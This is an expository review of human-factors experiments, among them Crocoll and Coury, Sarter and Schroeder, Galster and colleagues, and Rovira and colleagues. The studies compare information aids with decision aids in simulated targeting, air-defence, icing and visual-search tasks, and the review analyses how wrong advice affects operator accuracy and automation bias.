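# Information Aids and Decision Aids in Simulated Targeting and Missile Retargeting Tasks

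## The two kinds of aid and the tasks used to compare them

A military decision aid is a computer program that helps a person choose a target, a weapon or a course of action. Some aids gather, filter, list or analyse data and leave the choice of action to the person. Others rank the possible actions, recommend one or select one. Human-factors researchers call the first kind information automation and the second decision automation. Since 1990, a few experiments have compared both kinds in simulated targeting and missile-control tasks to test how well people choose with each when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

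*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used a simulation in which people had ten seconds to make a targeting decision, following rules worked out with military experts. Only artillery units could fire, and only at targets within 20 km. The artillery unit closest to the target had priority, and if two were equally close, the one nearer to headquarters fired. In an example with invented distances, an enemy rocket launcher is 6 km from a friendly battalion, 12 km from artillery units A3 and A5, 17 km from A1 and 23 km from A6. The battalion cannot fire, A6 is out of range, and A1 is farther from the launcher than A3 and A5. A3 is 8 km from headquarters and A5 is 14 km from it, so A3 should fire. Each step is easy, but the operator has only ten seconds and must also consider two other enemy units, one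 of which may be more dangerous than the launcher.

An information aid would list on the screen each pairing of the launcher with an artillery unit, the distance between the two, and the distance to headquarters. The operator would no longer have to judge distances by eye but would still have to apply the rules. A decision aid would also apply the rules. It might sort the pairings from best to worst, or show the best three, or show one line, "E2-A3", where E2 is the launcher's label.

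Choosing which unit will fire is one step in the military's sensor-to-shooter sequence. A drone, radar or forward observer detects something, and analysts or software work out what it is and where. Someone decides whether to attack it and with what, an order goes out, and a crew fires. Launchers move, so the sequence has to be fast. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) gave this as a reason for wanting automated aids, which would shorten the sequence by speeding up tactical decisions.

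In-flight retargeting is a variant in which the weapon is already in the air. The US Navy's Tomahawk, for example, is a long-range cruise missile for attacking targets on land. According to *Tomahawk*, a page from NAVAIR, the command that manages the navy's aircraft and missiles, the Block IV version joined the fleet in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. The link lets an operator redirect a missile in flight to any of 15 alternate targets stored in advance, or to any other GPS coordinates. When a new target appears, the operator therefore has to decide which of several missiles to divert, and the diverted missile's original target will not be hit unless another missile replaces it. An information aid might list the missiles and how soon each could arrive, while a decision aid would name the missile to send.

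### Stages and levels

Most of the terms used to compare such aids come from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They divided how a person handles a task into four stages and observed that a machine can support any of them.

The first stage, information acquisition, covers sensing, collecting and filtering data. In the launcher example, a program that hides every unit unable to fire works at this stage. The second, information analysis, covers combining data and drawing inferences from them, such as computing distances or predicting where the launcher will be in five minutes. The third, decision and action selection, is choosing among possible actions. The fourth, action implementation, is carrying out the chosen action, which here means sending the fire order. Parasuraman,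 Barnes and Cosenzo grouped the first two stages as information automation and the last two as decision automation. However, nearly all the targeting experiments concern the third stage and leave a person to give the order.

Each stage also has a level of automation, which is how much of that step the machine does, and the level can differ between stages. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo gave the example of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. They described its automation as relatively high for acquisition, analysis and decision selection but low for the final action, so a person kept control of the launch.

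The third stage is usually rated on a ten-level scale. The scale originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, their manipulator arms and their sensors. It reflects that setting, where an operator far from a partly autonomous machine has to decide how much to leave to it and how much to be told afterwards. The table paraphrases the version in the 2000 paper and adds the aids from the launcher example.

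| Level | What the computer does | Where the aids fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Bare map; filtered list of enemy units |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | All pairings, unsorted or ranked |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Top three |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Single recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Single recommendation with a "fire" button attached |
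| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | None |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | None |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | None |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person | None |

The fit is loose at level 2. The scale has no separate step for ranking, so an unsorted list of all pairings and a list sorted from best to worst both fall at that level. The usual classification, however, treats them as different kinds of aid. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, information automation may present possible courses of action, but it does not typically indicate how good each one is, and it leaves the raw data in view. By that test, the unsorted list is an information aid and the sorted list is a decision aid. Since the two displays differ in little except order,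 a reader may reasonably question whether the difference is enough to support a major theoretical distinction.

Researchers also label levels of automation differently, so a level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from. In the 2007 sensor-to-shooter experiment, "low", "medium" and "high" decision automation meant the ranked list, the top three and the single best choice, respectively. That "high" is only level 4 out of ten, and the person still makes the decision. Readers familiar with writing about autonomous weapons, where a high level might mean a machine that fires first and reports later, could badly misread the result. Some researchers count levels separately within each stage, others apply one scale to a whole task, and reviewers who pool many studies often merge stage and level into a single rank order called the degree of automation.

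### What the model predicted

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested that designers could automate information acquisition and analysis to a very high level with little loss of performance, particularly where the algorithms were highly reliable. For high-risk decisions, those that affect safety or involve killing, they advised a moderate level of decision automation, at which the operator takes part in the steps leading to the decision and makes the final choice.

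In 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo restated the advice, emphasizing reliability. They recommended keeping decision automation moderate unless the aid is certain to be right every time, which they thought was rarely possible. In any case, they did not expect lethal systems to be fully automated, because a person would have to be able to override the machine to keep the system safe, follow a change in the commander's goals, avoid hitting friendly forces, and deal with unforeseen events.

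"Moderate" is ambiguous here. If it means that a person makes the final decision, then every aid in the first four rows of the table qualifies, including the single recommendation, and the advice rules out very little. If it means that the person must also work through the options, a single recommendation may be more than moderate, since an operator can accept "E2-A3" without looking at any of the distances. The experiments help separate these readings because they show whether people who have the final say still work through the options themselves.

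### Scoring an aid that is sometimes wrong

In these experiments, a trial is usually one situation and one choice. Reliability is the share of trials on which the aid's output is correct. The experimenter normally sets it in advance by writing wrong advice into chosen trials, so an aid with 80 percent reliability over 100 trials gives wrong advice on 20. Routine performance is how well people do with the aid on trials where it is correct. A wrong-advice trial is one where the aid is wrong and the person could in principle discover it. The manual baseline is performance on the same task without an aid.

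An example with invented numbers shows why a study needs all of these. Say that people working alone choose correctly on 80 percent of trials. With an aid of 80 percent reliability they are right on 95 percent of the trials where it is correct and on 40 percent of the trials where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent.

A study that published only this average would show a small gain of four points. The separate scores show a gain of 15 points on four trials out of five and a loss of 40 points on the fifth. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. The average counts all errors alike, but Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that friendly troops or civilians can die when military personnel follow wrong advice about where to send missiles.

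If M is the manual score, C the score with correct advice and W the score with wrong advice, the aid raises average accuracy only if its reliability is above (M − W) / (C − W). With the same figures, this break-even point is 40 / 55, or about 73 percent. The formula assumes that C and W stay constant as reliability changes, but they may not, because people who often catch an aid in error may rely on it less.

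Without M, a researcher could see that accuracy falls from 95 to 40 percent when the advice is wrong, but not how much the aid contributed to the 95 or to the fall. The wrong-advice trials might have been difficult ones, on which unaided people would have scored 45. The safest baseline therefore measures unaided performance in the same situations or equally difficult ones. Decision time should be compared in the same way, because an operator who takes nine seconds to reject bad advice may choose correctly but too late. Researchers deliberately include few wrong-advice trials, so the score that matters most for safety is based on the fewest observations.

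On a wrong-advice trial, a person who acts on the incorrect advice makes a commission error. A person who rejects the advice and then picks another wrong unit also fails, but the advice did not dictate that choice. A commission error alone does not prove automation bias, which is a tendency to use an aid's output in place of seeking and weighing other information, because the operator may have checked the distances and misread them. To distinguish automation bias from misreading, an experimenter needs some record of checking, such as whether the person opened a window with the underlying data before answering.

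The two kinds of aid are also hard to compare because a mistake by an information aid is harder to define than a wrong recommendation. A list of distances can contain a wrong number, lack a row, or have correct figures even though the situation on the ground has changed. These problems differ in how easy they are to notice and how much harm they do. If an experimenter makes the decision aid recommend the wrong unit but leaves the information aid's figures accurate, the comparison favours the information aid. A fair test has to give both groups errors that do similar damage and that a careful person is about equally likely to catch.

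How the advice came to be wrong also matters. An aid can miscalculate and put A5 ahead of A3 even though it has the correct distances. An operator who has those distances on the screen and knows the rules can find the error by redoing the sum. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that even an aid with flawless algorithms can give bad advice, because its inputs, such as sensor readings, may be noisy. A missing input has the same effect. Suppose A3 has run out of ammunition and the aid has no data on ammunition. Its recommendation then follows correctly from the data it has, and an operator who checks the distances will find that they support it. Only an operator who heard about the ammunition over the radio and connects that report with the line on the screen can avoid the error. If no such report came, the operator had no way to know, and the trial does not count as a wrong-advice trial.

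An experiment in which the aid miscalculates its advice tests whether people check its work, while one in which the aid is missing a fact tests whether people use what they know from elsewhere. A display that shows all of the aid's data may help people a great deal in catching miscalculations but hardly at all in supplying the missing fact.

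## Early experiments on status displays and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990) compared status displays with recommendations ten years before Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens sorted automation into stages. Participants acted as air-defence operators. When an aircraft appeared, they had to judge by eye whether it was hostile, friendly or unknown, then decide whether to fire based on the rule of engagement in force. Under a "tight" rule they could fire only on hostile aircraft, while under a "free" rule they could also fire on unknown ones.

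Participants spent three sessions learning to identify 10 hostile and 10 friendly aircraft, pick out unknown types and apply the rules of engagement. For the fourth session, Crocoll and Coury divided them into four groups. One group worked unaided, a second saw the aircraft's status (the aid's identification of it as hostile, friendly or unknown), a third saw a recommendation to fire or hold fire, and the fourth saw both. The status display is an information aid, because the person still has to apply the rules of engagement, and the recommendation is a decision aid.

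The aid was wrong on 8 of 200 trials, a reliability of 96 percent. Crocoll and Coury recorded response times and the share of correct engagement decisions. All four groups chose correctly more than 96 percent of the time. The aided groups were faster than the unaided group but no more accurate, and the gain in speed did not differ significantly among the three kinds of aid. The three aided groups differed only on the eight trials when the aid was wrong. On those trials, people with the status display chose correctly 95 percent of the time, those with both displays 86 percent, and those with only the recommendation 80 percent.

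Averaged over all the trials, that 15-point gap is only 0.6 of a point. The recommendation also had no offsetting benefit in this experiment, because it saved no more time than the status display and did not improve accuracy. Unaided people were already close to perfect, so there was almost no room for any aid to improve their choices. The experiment therefore shows how much a wrong recommendation can harm performance on an easy, well-practised task, but it provides little evidence about how much a correct one might help on a hard task.

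Participants who had only the recommendation were right on 80 percent of the trials where it was wrong, so they overruled the aid four times out of five. If each person met all eight errors, the average participant accepted between one and two of them with the recommendation alone, about one with both displays, and less than one with the status display. Crocoll and Coury suspected that people with only the recommendation followed it blindly, but these participants plainly looked at the aircraft most of the time. The recommendation seems to have led them to skip or shorten that step on a minority of trials, although the scores alone do not show whether they skipped a check or made a mistake in it.

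The group with both displays is the most interesting for a designer, because adding the underlying information to a recommendation seems like an easy fix. Adding it recovered 6 of the 15 points. It may not have recovered more because someone who has already read "fire" has little need to read the status line. Another possible reason is that the same error can affect both displays. If an aid mistakes a hostile aircraft for a friendly one, it will label the aircraft friendly and recommend holding fire. The label will then appear to confirm the recommendation, and the user could detect the error only from the picture of the aircraft itself.

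The comparison may also have favored the status display, because a wrong recommendation to fire or hold fire is always the wrong action, while a wrong label is sometimes harmless. A person who takes a friendly aircraft for an unknown one still correctly holds fire under the tight rule, and a person who takes an unknown aircraft for a hostile one still correctly fires under the free rule. Under each rule, two of the six ways to mislabel an aircraft leave the decision unchanged. If the eight errors included any of these, the status group could trust the aid completely and still answer correctly on those trials. That could account for part of the 15-point gap, though how much depends on which errors Crocoll and Coury wrote into the trials.

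### When the status all but dictates the action

Airline pilots who fly into ice have less to check an aid against than Crocoll and Coury's participants, who could always check theirs against the aircraft on the screen. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) reported a survey of regional airline pilots in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, as part of a project to build an aid that would detect ice from its effects on how an aircraft flies. Of the 386 pilots who replied, 93 percent relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and may not look at all if they have no reason to suspect ice.

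The correct recovery from a stall caused by ice depends on where the ice is. If the main wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. When the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and raise the flaps. Because these recoveries are nearly opposite, treating one condition as the other can turn a manageable problem into a stall.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested whether an aid would help pilots respond to in-flight icing. Of 27 commercial pilots, nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving-base simulator, which reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or controls. Eight approaches had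 ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on.

They counted stalls and early buffets, buffet being the shaking that warns of a stall. The figures below combine the two displays.

| | No aid | Accurate aid | Inaccurate aid |
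|---|---|---|---|
| Early buffet | 20.56% | 7.87% | 73.61% |
| Stall | 30.00% | 18.08% | 88.89% |

An accurate aid cut the stall rate by about 12 points and an inaccurate one raised it by about 59. Weighting the two by the aid's reliability gives

0.7 × 18.08 + 0.3 × 88.89 = 39 percent,

which is worse than the 30 percent of pilots who had no aid. By the break-even formula, an aid with these effects would have to be right about 83 percent of the time before it reduced stalls at all.

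That sum may make the aid look worse than it was. The unaided percentages correspond to 37 and 54 flights out of 180, which is all 20 approaches for each of nine pilots, including each pilot's four without ice. The inaccurate-aid percentages correspond to 53 and 64 flights out of 72, or four flights for each of the 18 aided pilots. If that is how Sarter and Schroeder counted, the unaided rate includes flights without ice. If all 54 unaided stalls happened on the 144 icy approaches, the stall rate in ice was 37.5 percent, and the break-even reliability drops to about 73 percent. The aid would then have done roughly as much good as harm overall. Under either count, it would still have done great harm on the flights where its advice was wrong.

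Bragg and colleagues, whose co-authors included Sarter, wrote that inaccurate information pushed performance below the unaided level with both the status display and the command display. Sarter and Schroeder found that it did more harm with commands, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. But the combined figures limit how much the two displays can have differed in stalls. The two groups were the same size and together stalled on 88.89 percent of flights with wrong advice. Even if the command group stalled on every such flight, the status group must have stalled on nearly 78 percent of theirs. In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, by comparison, the aid's errors barely hurt the status group's performance.

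The two experiments used the same words for rather different aids. In the icing task, the ice could be in either of two places, each with one correct recovery. A trained pilot who reads "tailplane" knows almost automatically what to do, so a status display commits the pilot almost as firmly as a command does. Crocoll and Coury's participants also had a short step from status to action, but they could see the aircraft and had spent three sessions learning to recognise it. The icing pilots' independent evidence was mostly the feel of the aircraft, and they might already have begun the wrong recovery by the time it shook in a way that indicated where the ice was. Haste was probably a smaller factor, since the encounters often lasted more than a minute after ice first appeared.

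This also makes it hard to attribute the stalls to automation bias, which would require that the pilot had other information available and did not use it. If a pilot has no other evidence about where the ice is and knows that the aid is right 70 percent of the time, following the aid gives a 70 percent chance of the right recovery, while guessing gives 50 percent. Following the aid every time is then the best choice, even though the pilot will be wrong whenever the aid is.

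Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command display might be better when a pilot has to react to something urgent, such as a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favoured a status display when there was more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But these conditions overlap. A stall close to the ground is urgent, and the wrong response can kill everyone on board, so the advice supports both displays in the case the researchers were studying.

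The preference for status displays also rested on a difference between two groups of nine. Sarter returned to the question in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. This experiment did not replicate the finding that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status displays. One failure to replicate does not prove that the two displays are equally dangerous, especially since instructors may turn a status into an action faster than other pilots, and half of them had extra information about the aid. But the icing studies now offer only weak support for the claim that wrong recommendations are worse than wrong status displays, and much stronger support for the claim that both can be very harmful.

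McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment mainly tested the effect of showing pilots updates on an aid's confidence. They told 15 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall and showed the other 15 a continually updated indication of its confidence. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right on, say, 70 percent of flights can't tell which flights those are, and so can only follow it on every flight or distrust it on every flight. Updates let the pilot doubt the aid on particular flights. The pilots who saw the updates stalled significantly less often, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

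That last result suggests that a count of accepted advice misses whether people later correct their mistakes. Two aids could lead people into the same number of commission errors but differ in how many of those errors people undo. This difference matters more for flying, or for steering a missile already in the air, than for a single decision to fire. A pilot who begins the wrong recovery can notice that the aircraft is getting worse and try something else, but an operator who fires on a friendly aircraft usually cannot take the shot back.

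### Where to look and whether to fire

A third line of work used a brief visual search task. In *The Application of a Qualitative Model of Human-Interaction with Automation*, Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) had 24 people search a crowded display for a known target and respond within 2.5 seconds that it was present or absent. Depending on the condition, participants got a cue to the target's location, a cue reading "fire" or "no fire", both cues or neither. Each person worked at a single reliability of 90, 70 or 50 percent, so each level had only eight people if the groups were equal.

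The location cue helped most. People chose correctly more often with it than unaided at all three reliability levels, even when it was wrong half the time. The "fire" cue improved accuracy only at 90 percent reliability. It made little difference at 70 percent and reduced accuracy at 50 percent. People also reached correct answers faster with the location cue than unaided, especially when it was more reliable. With the "fire" cue, correct answers took about as long as they did unaided.

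At first sight it is odd that a cue which is wrong half the time could help anyone. A simplified example shows how it can. Say the display holds 20 objects, one of them the target, and a person looks at them one at a time. Without a cue it takes 10.5 looks on average to find the target. Now suppose the person always looks first at the spot the cue indicates. When the cue is right, one look is enough. When it is wrong, the person has used up one look and has 19 objects left, which takes 10 more on average. With a cue that is right half the time, the average is therefore

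0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 looks.

At 70 percent reliability it falls to 4, and at 90 percent to 2. Checking the cue takes one look, so a careful person loses very little when the cue is wrong.

The "fire" cue offers no such shortcut, because checking it requires searching the display, which is the whole task. A person who trusts the cue without checking saves time but is right only as often as the cue is. The response times suggest that people mostly kept searching. They may have relied on the cue when time was running out, which would help at 90 percent reliability but not at 50 percent, where a cue with two possible values is no better than a coin toss.

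People who had both cues also did poorly when reliability was low, although they could have ignored the "fire" cue once they found it worthless and used the location cue alone. A likely reason is that the combination removed the need to check. A location cue directs the eye to an object but leaves the person to judge whether it is the target. Adding "fire" supplies that judgment, so a hurried person can respond without identifying the object. Crocoll and Coury's participants showed a similar weakness when they had both a recommendation and a status, although their aid was right 96 percent of the time.

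*Effects of Information Automation and Decision-Aiding Cueing* (2002), by Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman, reports another experiment with the same search task, with separate results for correct and incorrect cues. Both the location cue and the "fire" cue raised accuracy above the unaided level when correct and lowered it below that level when incorrect. The drop from correct to incorrect was larger for the location cue, whereas Crocoll and Coury had found a larger drop for recommendations than for status displays.

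The example with 20 objects would predict a loss of half a look, far too little to explain such a drop. People are evidently less methodical than the example assumes, or the deadline leaves them no time to recover. A year earlier, Galster, Bolia and colleagues (2001) had tested the location cue by itself, with 10 or 20 distracting objects on the display, in *Effects of Automated Cueing on Decision Implementation in a Visual Search Task*. Wrong cues reduced accuracy significantly only with 20 distracting objects, when more trials also ran past the 2.5-second limit. This fits the idea that wrong cues reduce accuracy by using up time, since a sparse display leaves people enough time to look elsewhere. It does not rule out that people also sometimes look where the cue indicates, find nothing and respond "absent" without searching further.

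The results of the two 2002 experiments are compatible. An aid can greatly improve performance when it is right, greatly impair it when it is wrong, and still help on average, as the location cue seems to have done. Finding the target was nearly all the work in this task, and the location cue did most of the finding. In the air-defence task, applying the rule was part of the work, and the recommendation took over that part. The harm from an error may therefore depend on how much of the difficult part of a task the aid has taken over, and that part will not always be choosing an action.

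The search experiments cannot show whether stage itself matters, because the two cues also differed in content. One indicated where the target was and the other how to respond, and they were not equally informative even when they were equally reliable. With 20 objects on the display, a random guess at the target's location would be right 5 percent of the time, so a location cue that is right half the time is ten times as accurate as guessing, while a "fire" cue that is right half the time is no better than guessing. A reviewer who classified the location cue as early-stage and the "fire" cue as late-stage would attribute to stage a difference that may come entirely from the cues' content. Crocoll and Coury's design was less confounded, because the aid's recommendation came from applying the rule of engagement to its identification of the aircraft.

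None of these experiments varied the aid's reliability in a task that required a substantial decision. Crocoll and Coury used a military decision task, but with only one form of recommendation and one very high level of reliability. Sarter and Schroeder tested professionals in a realistic simulator, also with one form of advice and one level of reliability. Galster and colleagues varied reliability, but their participants had little to decide beyond whether the target was present. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wrote that previous studies had kept the aid's unreliability fixed. This is true of the first two experiments, but it overlooks the search experiment by Galster and colleagues, which Parasuraman had helped to run.

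No one had yet tested whether a ranked list of options misleads people less than a single best option, or whether either becomes more dangerous as the aid becomes more reliable. Rovira and colleagues designed their sensor-to-shooter experiment to answer both questions, using several forms of recommendation, at more than one level of reliability, in a targeting task where people had to weigh options against each other.

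## The sensor-to-shooter experiment of 2007

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) reported the experiment in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They did this unaided and with four aids. One aid only listed information, and the other three ranked or recommended choices. The researchers made the aids correct on either 80 or 60 percent of trials.

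The same three researchers had already described the task in *Effects of Unreliable Automation on Decision Making in Command and Control* (2002). That paper has the same two reliability levels, three forms of decision automation and much the same result. It may cover some of the same data, so it would be unwise to count the two as separate evidence.

*Effects of Information and Decision Automation on Multi-Task Performance* (Rovira, Zinni and Parasuraman, 2002) is a better candidate for independent support, as it used a different task. Participants worked on the MAT battery, a set of simplified cockpit jobs, such as tracking a target and watching gauges, that one person does at the same time. Their performance fell when an aid was wrong, and fell further with a decision aid than with an information aid. Their detections also fell more when the more reliable aid erred than when the less reliable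 one did. The sensor-to-shooter experiment tested whether the same pattern holds when people have to weigh military options.

### The screen and the rules

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described a screen with three windows. A flat map on the right showed enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, friendly artillery in green and one headquarters in blue. Participants entered their choices in a task window, with the aid's help. The third window held a communications module, where they did a second task while choosing targets. Researchers often add a second task because people attend to it only when the first one leaves them time, so their score on it roughly measures spare capacity. Rovira and colleagues also asked participants to rate their workload, their trust in the aid and their confidence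 in themselves.

Parasuraman and colleagues described the rules for the version they ran in 2012, which had three enemy units, three battalions and six artillery units. Enemy units closer to headquarters counted as more dangerous. The other rules were the same as in the launcher example. Only artillery could fire, the target had to be within 20 km, the closest artillery unit had priority, and distance to headquarters broke ties.

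The table below extends that example to a full map, with invented distances in kilometres. E2 is the launcher, and E1 and E3 are the other two enemy units.

| | To E1 | To E2 | To E3 | To headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14 | 17 | 44 | 17 |
| A2 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 11 |
| A3 | 18 | 12 | 35 | 8 |
| A4 | 34 | 28 | 13 | 16 |
| A5 | 35 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| A6 | 43 | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Headquarters | 23 | 15 | 27 | – |

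E2 is the most dangerous enemy unit because it is closest to headquarters. Distance to headquarters also decides between A3 and A5, so the correct answer is again E2-A3.

A person working unaided sees only coloured units on a map, without these numbers. Nine friendly units and three enemies make 27 pairings. The rules exclude nine because battalions cannot fire and another ten because the target is out of range, which leaves eight. An operator who starts with the most dangerous enemy can ignore most of the map, which may be how people managed the task in the ten seconds allowed. The hardest thing to see on this map is that A3 and A5 are equally far from the launcher.

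The rules leave unclear whether to start with the enemy closest to headquarters or with the closest pair of opposing units. Under one rule, an artillery unit equally far from two enemies should attack the one closer to headquarters. This rule would be unnecessary if participants had already picked the enemy closest to headquarters, so it makes more sense if the distance between opposing units comes first and the distance to headquarters only settles ties. Here both readings give E2-A3, because no artillery unit is within 12 km of E1 or E3. But if A4 were two kilometres closer to E3, the first reading would still give E2-A3 and the second would give E3-A4. In the 2012 version, participants saw worked examples and then practised, so they probably learned which reading applied. Even so, some wrong answers in a task like this may come from unclear rules rather than the aid.

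### What each aid would show

The next table shows what the four aids would display for this map, assuming the decision aids put the most dangerous enemy first and then sort by distance. The three figures after each pairing in the information list are the distances between the two units, from the enemy to headquarters, and from the artillery unit to headquarters.

| Line | Information aid | Low decision aid | Medium decision aid | High decision aid |
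|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1-A1 (14, 23, 17) | E2-A3 | E2-A3 | E2-A3 |
| 2 | E1-A2 (16, 23, 11) | E2-A5 | E2-A5 | |
| 3 | E1-A3 (18, 23, 8) | E2-A1 | E2-A1 | |
| 4 | E2-A1 (17, 15, 17) | E1-A1 | | |
| 5 | E2-A3 (12, 15, 8) | E1-A2 | | |
| 6 | E2-A5 (12, 15, 14) | E1-A3 | | |
| 7 | E3-A4 (13, 27, 16) | E3-A4 | | |
| 8 | E3-A6 (15, 27, 20) | E3-A6 | | |

With the information aid, a person still has to apply the rules. Three lines have the smallest enemy distance to headquarters, 15. Two of those have the smallest distance between units, 12, so the person chooses between them using the artillery unit's distance to headquarters. This takes three quick comparisons, and the person doesn't have to judge any distances by eye. With any of the decision aids, a person who trusts the aid only has to read the top line.

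The information list and the low decision aid contain the same eight pairings and differ mainly in that the decision aid ranks them, which makes this the most informative comparison in the experiment. If people follow errors in the ranked list but not in the unranked one, then ranking alone is enough to change how they choose. However, the two aids may also differ in content. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo mention distances only when they describe the information list. If the ranked list left them out, its users had to go back to the map to check the order.

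### When the aid was right

Correct advice made people significantly faster than they were unaided. In their 2007 abstract, Rovira and colleagues gave this as the benefit of reliable automation and did not mention a gain in accuracy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reported that correct advice also made choices more accurate. They also reported that decision aids helped more than the information aid, and that the benefit was smallest with the ranked list, larger with the top three choices, and largest with the single best choice.

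One would expect that order, since each step leaves the person less to do. Correct advice could have improved accuracy by at most 11 percentage points, because unaided participants already chose correctly on 89 percent of trials. Speed had more room to improve, and the army also wanted speed from such aids.

### When the aid was wrong

When the aid gave wrong advice, accuracy fell to 70 percent, 19 points below the unaided level. At 80 percent reliability, wrong advice lowered accuracy more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60 percent reliability, wrong advice lowered accuracy with both kinds of aid.

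Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the fall drastic and wrote that it occurred only with decision automation, not with information automation. This claim is stronger than the one Rovira and colleagues made in their abstract, although Parasuraman was an author of both papers. The abstract contradicts it at 60 percent reliability. At 80 percent, Rovira and colleagues reported only that errors hurt performance more with the decision aids, so errors may also have done slight harm with the information aid. Anyone who knows the experiment only from the later account could conclude that it showed errors in an information display to be harmless, which it did not.

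The drop in performance at 60 percent reliability is also a little puzzling. If frequent errors put people on their guard, those with the information list should have become more careful too. Perhaps they did, but checking the listed distances means measuring them again on the map, which is the whole unaided task, started late because they have already spent time on the list. The sample of 18 may also have been too small to show a difference between the two kinds of aid at this reliability.

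A score of 70 percent means that participants rejected the wrong advice at least seven times out of ten, so they were not generally following it blindly. Some failures with an aid must have been ordinary mistakes rather than commission errors, because unaided people also got 11 percent of trials wrong.

A rough model shows how little blind following it takes to produce the fall. Suppose that people accept the advice unread on a fraction *f* of trials and otherwise do the task themselves, with their usual accuracy of 89 percent. On wrong-advice trials they are then correct on (1 − *f*) × 89 percent, which equals 70 when *f* is about 0.21. Skipping the check on roughly one trial in five would be enough. On trials where the aid is right, the same habit gives

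0.21 × 100 + 0.79 × 89 = 91 percent,

a gain of only two points. At 80 percent reliability, average accuracy would be about 87 percent, which is slightly worse than having no aid. What the person would gain is time.

The model underestimates accuracy with the aid if a suggestion also helps people who do check, for instance by showing them where to look first. This seems likely, because when Parasuraman and colleagues reused the task in 2012, average accuracy with an 80 percent reliable aid was above the unaided level. The model still shows how the task differs from the icing studies. A pilot who cannot see where the ice is does best to follow an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. In the targeting task, people working alone scored 89 percent, and always following the aid would have lowered this to 80 or 60 percent, depending on its reliability. Accepting its advice unchecked was therefore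 a mistake, at least if accuracy mattered more than speed.

The break-even formula gives a second view of the same numbers. With 89 percent unaided and 70 percent on wrong-advice trials, an aid that is right 80 percent of the time raises average accuracy only if people score above

(89 − 0.2 × 70) / 0.8 = 93.75 percent

when it is right. At 60 percent reliability, the required score would be above 100, so an aid with these effects could only lower average accuracy. The second result assumes that wrong advice did as much harm at 60 percent reliability as at 80, which it probably did not. If people still chose correctly on 80 percent of wrong-advice trials, they would need just over 95 percent on the others. That is possible, but it requires people to do very well with an aid that is wrong two times in five.

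### Why the better aid did more harm when it failed

The most widely noted result is that the extra harm from wrong recommendations was greater when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called this a paradox of decision automation. As an imperfect aid becomes more reliable, people rely on it more and are more likely to follow it when it fails. The results for the MAT battery are consistent with this.

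The finding concerns the harm done by each error, so it does not show that a designer should prefer the less reliable aid, which makes more errors. Suppose that wrong advice lowers accuracy by 19 points at 80 percent reliability and by 12 points (an invented figure) at 60 percent. Over 100 trials, the more reliable aid causes 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 extra wrong decisions and the less reliable one causes 40 × 0.12 = 4.8. At these two levels of reliability, the more reliable aid causes more wrong decisions in total only if each of its errors does more than twice as much harm. Even then, it also gives correct advice on 20 more trials out of 100, and people save time on those.

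The paradox matters more when some errors are much worse than others. If an aid fails mainly in rare situations where the likely mistake is to fire on friendly troops, people will be least prepared for the failures that do the most harm. Average accuracy could then rise even as the worst errors become more common. The experiment could not test this because it counted all wrong pairings equally.

The experiment also tested only two levels of reliability. An army would require many real aids to be right far more than 80 percent of the time, and two levels cannot show whether the harm per error keeps growing above that. Crocoll and Coury's aid was right 96 percent of the time, and their participants still overruled its wrong recommendations on four trials out of five. That is better than the 70 percent in the sensor-to-shooter task, even though their aid failed far less often, which suggests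 that reliability matters less than how hard it is to check the advice. Their participants had trained for three sessions to recognise the aircraft, whereas those in the sensor-to-shooter task had to compare distances across a map.

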